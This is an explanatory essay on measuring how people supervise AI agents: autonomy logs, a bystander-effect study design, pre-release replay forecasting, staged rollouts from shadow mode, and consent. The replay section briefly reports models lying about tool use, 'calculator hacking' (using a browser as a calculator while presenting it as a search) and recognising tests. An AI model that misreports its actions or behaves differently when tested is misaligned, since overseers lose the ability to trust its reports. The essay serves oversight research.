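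Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs to study how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. Users can approve each action or let the agent run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This fits both figures, because someone who approves each action can refuse it and rarely needs to interrupt.

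Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that the product asks for approval by default, so some people may simply have found the setting that changes this, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Survivorship bias could also produce the rise. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run and the other 80 never do. If all of the 20 but only 30 of the 80 continue to 750 sessions, the share rises from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed their habits. The users in this analysis had signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and were hardly typical. Following the same people from their first session would distinguish changes in habits from changes in who remains.

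The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. A researcher who saw only this figure might think that people were supervising less, while one who saw only the interruptions per turn among experienced users might think that they were supervising more. A log from a one-person tool also has no record of colleagues. In a team chat, one engineer may interrupt the agent long after several others wanted it stopped.

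### Testing whether colleagues stop answering

One of Team Agent's users described a "bystander effect", in which colleagues stop answering a request once the agent has reacted to it. An interview alone cannot establish this causal claim, but researchers can use logs to test part of it.

The measure is the time to first human reply, which is the working time between a request for help and a colleague's first message responding to it. Messages from the agent, emoji, and further messages from the person who asked do not count. Requests that nobody answers stay in the data as "no reply by the end of the next working day", because dropping them would hide the worst cases.

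Response times for people and bots need to be measured separately, because a single "time to first response" would mean something different in different kinds of thread. *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (2026) reports that in discussions of proposed code changes, the median first response took 34 minutes from bots and 15.6 hours from people. Where both responded, a bot was first 70% of the time. In threads about bugs and other issues, people were faster, with medians of about 60 days for bots and four days for people.

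Comparing answer times between requests the agent reacted to and those it did not is misleading. Suppose colleagues answer half of all requests after one minute and the other half after thirty, whatever the agent does. If the agent reacts after two minutes to any request still unanswered, it reacts only to the slow half. Requests with a reaction then take thirty minutes to answer and the others take one, even though the agent did not delay any answers.

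To avoid this, the researcher starts timing each request two minutes after it is made and leaves out any already answered by then. They then compare teams that received the agent with similar teams that did not, before and after it arrived. The figures in this invented example are the share of open requests that a colleague answered within the next hour.

| Teams | Month before | Second month after | Change |
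|---|---|---|---|
| Received the agent | 60% | 46% | −14 points |
| Did not receive it | 58% | 54% | −4 points |

Replies became rarer in both sets of teams, perhaps because of a release, so the agent's estimated effect is the change in the teams that had it minus the change in the others, or −14 − (−4) = −10 points. This assumes that without the agent both sets would have changed by the same amount. With 200 requests behind each percentage, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −24 to +4, which is too wide to show whether the agent made replies rarer or more common. With 800, it runs from −17 to −3, or somewhat wider because requests within a team resemble one another.

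Several other causes could produce the same drop:

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| People now ask harder questions, because the agent handles the easy ones | Have raters score each request's difficulty without knowing which month or team it came from |
| More requests arrive late in the day | Compare requests from the same hours and weekdays |
| Colleagues answer in person or in a private chat | Ask the person who made the request, on the same day |
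| The agent has already solved the problem | Record when the problem was solved, and by whom |

*Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) notes that proposed changes to software projects get faster responses when they arrive during working hours and slower responses when they are large.

The researcher should decide in advance what would count against the claim, such as replies slowing before the agent was deployed, or slowing just as much for requests the agent ignored. If people get solutions sooner than before, the silence may be harmless. To reject the claim, the confidence interval has to exclude any drop large enough to matter, say five points; a non-significant difference is not enough.

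If replies become rarer, interviews can help explain why. The researcher shows each engineer ten threads that the engineer read but did not answer, some with a reaction from the agent and some without, and asks why they didn't reply to each one. "I thought the agent had it" supports the claim, while "I had no idea what the answer was" does not. If engineers give the first reason but the logs show no drop in replies, they may be remembering one or two striking cases.

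A positive result would apply only to this agent, since only the generic AI participants in *AI-human hybrid conversations* reduced replies between people. In the same experiment, people who received a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and without AI nobody received one that quickly. An agent's quick reaction might therefore keep the asker in the thread, but the time to first human reply would not measure that benefit.

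### Replaying old conversations

Logs can also help test an unreleased version of an agent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how to do this with ChatGPT. The researchers cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate their forecast was.

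In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their median forecast of how often a fault would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts.

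Replaying conversations was only about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, though replay was more useful where something had changed. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but according to the paper, they include an improvement to the method that the researchers made after the model's release and before they looked at the outcomes.

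The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product rather than to changes in what users asked.

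Replay solves one problem with artificial tests, which is that a model can recognize them. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all conventional test cases.

When an agent uses tools, replaying a session also means reproducing the agent's environment, and letting an unreleased agent edit live files would be dangerous. In a study of 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff, a second language model therefore simulated the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original session, the code as it was that day and a store of past responses, another model could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

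Testing a team agent would require one important change to the method. The researchers replayed moments when a user had just written to ChatGPT and expected an answer. A proactive agent can make a mistake at any moment, so a tester has to query the new version after every message in the engineers' old thread. As with threads recorded in a wizard study, the old thread is a poor guide to what would happen next once the new version's remarks differ from the original ones. Replay can show that a new version would offer twice as many meetings, but testers would have to ask the engineers whether they would mind.

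Most outsiders have no private logs to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, propose that governments and independent researchers use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on 100,000 public chats from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Public chats between one person and ChatGPT would probably be a much poorer substitute for a team's threads. Even OpenAI's main study left out conversations from business customers and conversations with attached files.

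### How companies evaluate the agents they run

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked people who build agents how they evaluate them. They received 306 survey responses and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. They found that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check whether the agent's output is correct.

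The 74% figure is based on only 31 of the 306 people surveyed. The researchers kept the 86 responses about agents in full or pilot use, and 31 of those answered this question, 23 of whom said they used human evaluation. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, and 52% said they used a language model as a judge. The answers therefore show that most respondents use human evaluation, but not that they depend on it "primarily", as the abstract says. The 2026 conference version, *Characterizing Agents in Production*, has the same wording.

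Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, A/B tests and monitoring. Some teams had a language model rate its confidence in each output. Experts then checked the outputs with low ratings and a random sample of the others. The random sample is essential for finding errors in outputs that the model rated highly.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants came largely from their own professional networks and from companies willing to talk. The restriction to deployed agents matters even more for anyone who wants to copy the methods used to build them. Suppose companies build 100 agents, half with human evaluation and half without, and 60% of the first half and 20% of the second reach deployment. In a survey of the 40 deployed agents, 30 of them, or 75%, would have used human evaluation. The share would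 be the same if human evaluation made no difference and 75% of all agents had it from the start. Researchers would need data on the abandoned agents to distinguish these two cases.

### Silent running, replies, then unprompted action

Some of Team Agent's users thought an agent should earn its freedom to act. P11 compared the agent to a junior employee who gets easy tasks first, and P13 said they might accept more initiative from an agent that had earned it. In a staged release, the employer gives the agent more freedom only when it has met a standard set in advance.

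The release begins with silent running, also called shadow mode. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines this as running the agent on real inputs while blocking its effects on the outside world. The team agent reads the chat and records the messages it would have posted, and the engineers later mark the ones they would have wanted.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a silent trial of software that monitors a working LLM agent for plausible-looking faults. On the first day, the software raised a false alarm about star ratings, which repeat for a legitimate reason. The false alarm would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed the cause before anyone had to deal with the alarms. The software then raised no alarms for 26 days, which is encouraging but still compatible with false alarms on up to 11% of days. Because there were no alarms, those 26 days also provide no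 evidence that the software catches real faults.

After silent running, the agent answers people who tag it, and only then does it act unprompted. The thresholds below are examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Move on when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Record the messages it would have posted | Teams would have wanted at least 70 of 100, and none revealed anything private | Not applicable |
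| Replies on request | Answer people who tag it | At least 180 of 200 replies over four weeks needed no correction | It reveals something private, or more than 5 of the last 20 replies needed correction |
| Unprompted action | Post one kind of message, at most twice a week per team | Teams ask for another kind, which starts in silent running | It reveals something private, or teams wanted fewer than 10 of the last 20 messages |

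The number of messages matters as much as the percentage. In the earlier scoring example, interruptions were worthwhile only if the team welcomed more than 60% of them. An agent at exactly 60% has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but only a 2–3% chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 right. One team with two suitable moments a month would take more than four years to produce 100 proposed meeting offers, while forty such teams would take about five weeks. A small company therefore has to accept weaker evidence or borrow results from a similar company.

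The standard for moving the agent back a stage is lower than the one for moving it on, so that it doesn't change stage after every unlucky week. If teams want 70% of its messages in the long run, there is only about a 2% chance that fewer than ten of any given twenty will be welcome. If the rate has dropped to 40%, the chance is about 76%. A single serious disclosure is enough to move the agent back, because even a long clean record cannot rule out rare failures.

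Each stage leaves something untested. When an agent runs silently, the people judging its messages have not been interrupted by them, and the trial cannot show whether the agent's reactions would make colleagues stop talking. Success with requests is weak evidence that the agent will act well unprompted, because people who ask for an answer want one. The first weeks of each stage are therefore a new test, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited releases with stopping rules set beforehand.

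*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, lists questions to answer before giving an agent more authority. For the meeting offer, the questions would include which messages the agent bases an offer on, whether it can change a calendar, how it shows that it is unsure, and how someone can undo a booking. The survey recommends returning an agent to silent running if its unsupported actions increase or if the monitoring changes. A new language model is an equally good reason to do so, even if it scores higher on benchmarks.

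Some companies let users decide when to give an agent more autonomy. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that programmers began by approving every edit and command, and switched to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. This is sensible for a personal tool, because the person who misjudges the agent is usually the one who deals with the consequences. In a team, however, the most confident engineer could switch on unprompted messages for seven others. Users can also become more confident only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

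### Who takes part, and whose messages the agent reads

Teams that volunteer for a trial are often curious about AI, have time to spare or have a manager who likes the idea. The people who stay until the end are even more favourable. For example, if 40 teams try an agent, the 25 still using it after six months might rate it 4.2 out of 5, while the 15 that stopped would rate it 2.0. A survey of current users would then give an average of 4.2, although the average across all 40 teams is about 3.4. A researcher should therefore list every team that was offered the agent, including those that refused, and interview people soon after they stop using it. The researcher should also track individuals, because a team can keep an agent that some of its members have muted.

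Consent also affects who is in the sample. If each of eight engineers has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all eight agree in only 43% of teams. Requiring unanimous consent is fair, but it leaves the researcher with unusually willing teams. The researcher could instead hide the messages of anyone who objects, but if that person often answers first, the measured time to first human reply will be wrong. Someone who objects may still let the researcher keep the times of their messages without the text. If not, the researcher should leave the team out of this measure and report how many teams were excluded for this reason.

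Team Agent's consent forms and #NoAgent tag do not protect a bystander, such as a salesperson who asks one question in the channel or a customer whose complaint somebody pastes into it. OpenAI replayed only the conversations of users who had allowed such use of their data, and removed identifying details first, but the person who types cannot give permission on behalf of everyone they write about. A company can reduce the problem in several ways:

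- post a notice in the channel, and repeat it to each newcomer;
- keep the agent away from anything people wrote before the notice;
- store times and roles instead of text wherever the measure allows;
- delete a bystander's messages on request;
- never show managers the results for individuals, because reply times can easily become a performance score.

These protections have to begin with silent running, because the agent already reads everything and people forget about it more easily when it doesn't post. For MalleableSpace, Chen and colleagues went further and looked only at work that participants chose to show them. This protected unfinished ideas, but the resulting record probably favours the sessions people were proud of.

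### The effect of being studied

One objection to telling people about a study is that knowing about it will change their behavior. Engineers who know that someone is timing their replies may answer faster and be more patient with the agent.

Hutchinson and colleagues assume that a technology probe will change how people behave, and they study the change. This approach works well for finding design ideas, but not for estimating how much an agent slows down replies.

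Studying the teams without the agent in exactly the same way as the teams with it best protects an estimate of the agent's effect from changes caused by the study itself. Suppose colleagues normally take 40 minutes to reply without the agent and 50 with it, and being studied makes everyone ten minutes faster. The researcher will record 30 and 40 minutes, and the difference is still ten.

This fails if being studied changes the agent's effect. Engineers who know that the study is about unanswered requests may take more care to answer those the agent has reacted to. The delay would then disappear from the data but continue in teams that aren't being studied. Researchers can make this less likely by describing the study in general terms, as one about team communication, and by collecting logs for months, so that people have time to return to their habits. They can also ask permission to use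 logs from before the study was announced. If replies sped up in the week of the announcement and slowed again a month later, the early weeks are a poor guide to ordinary work.
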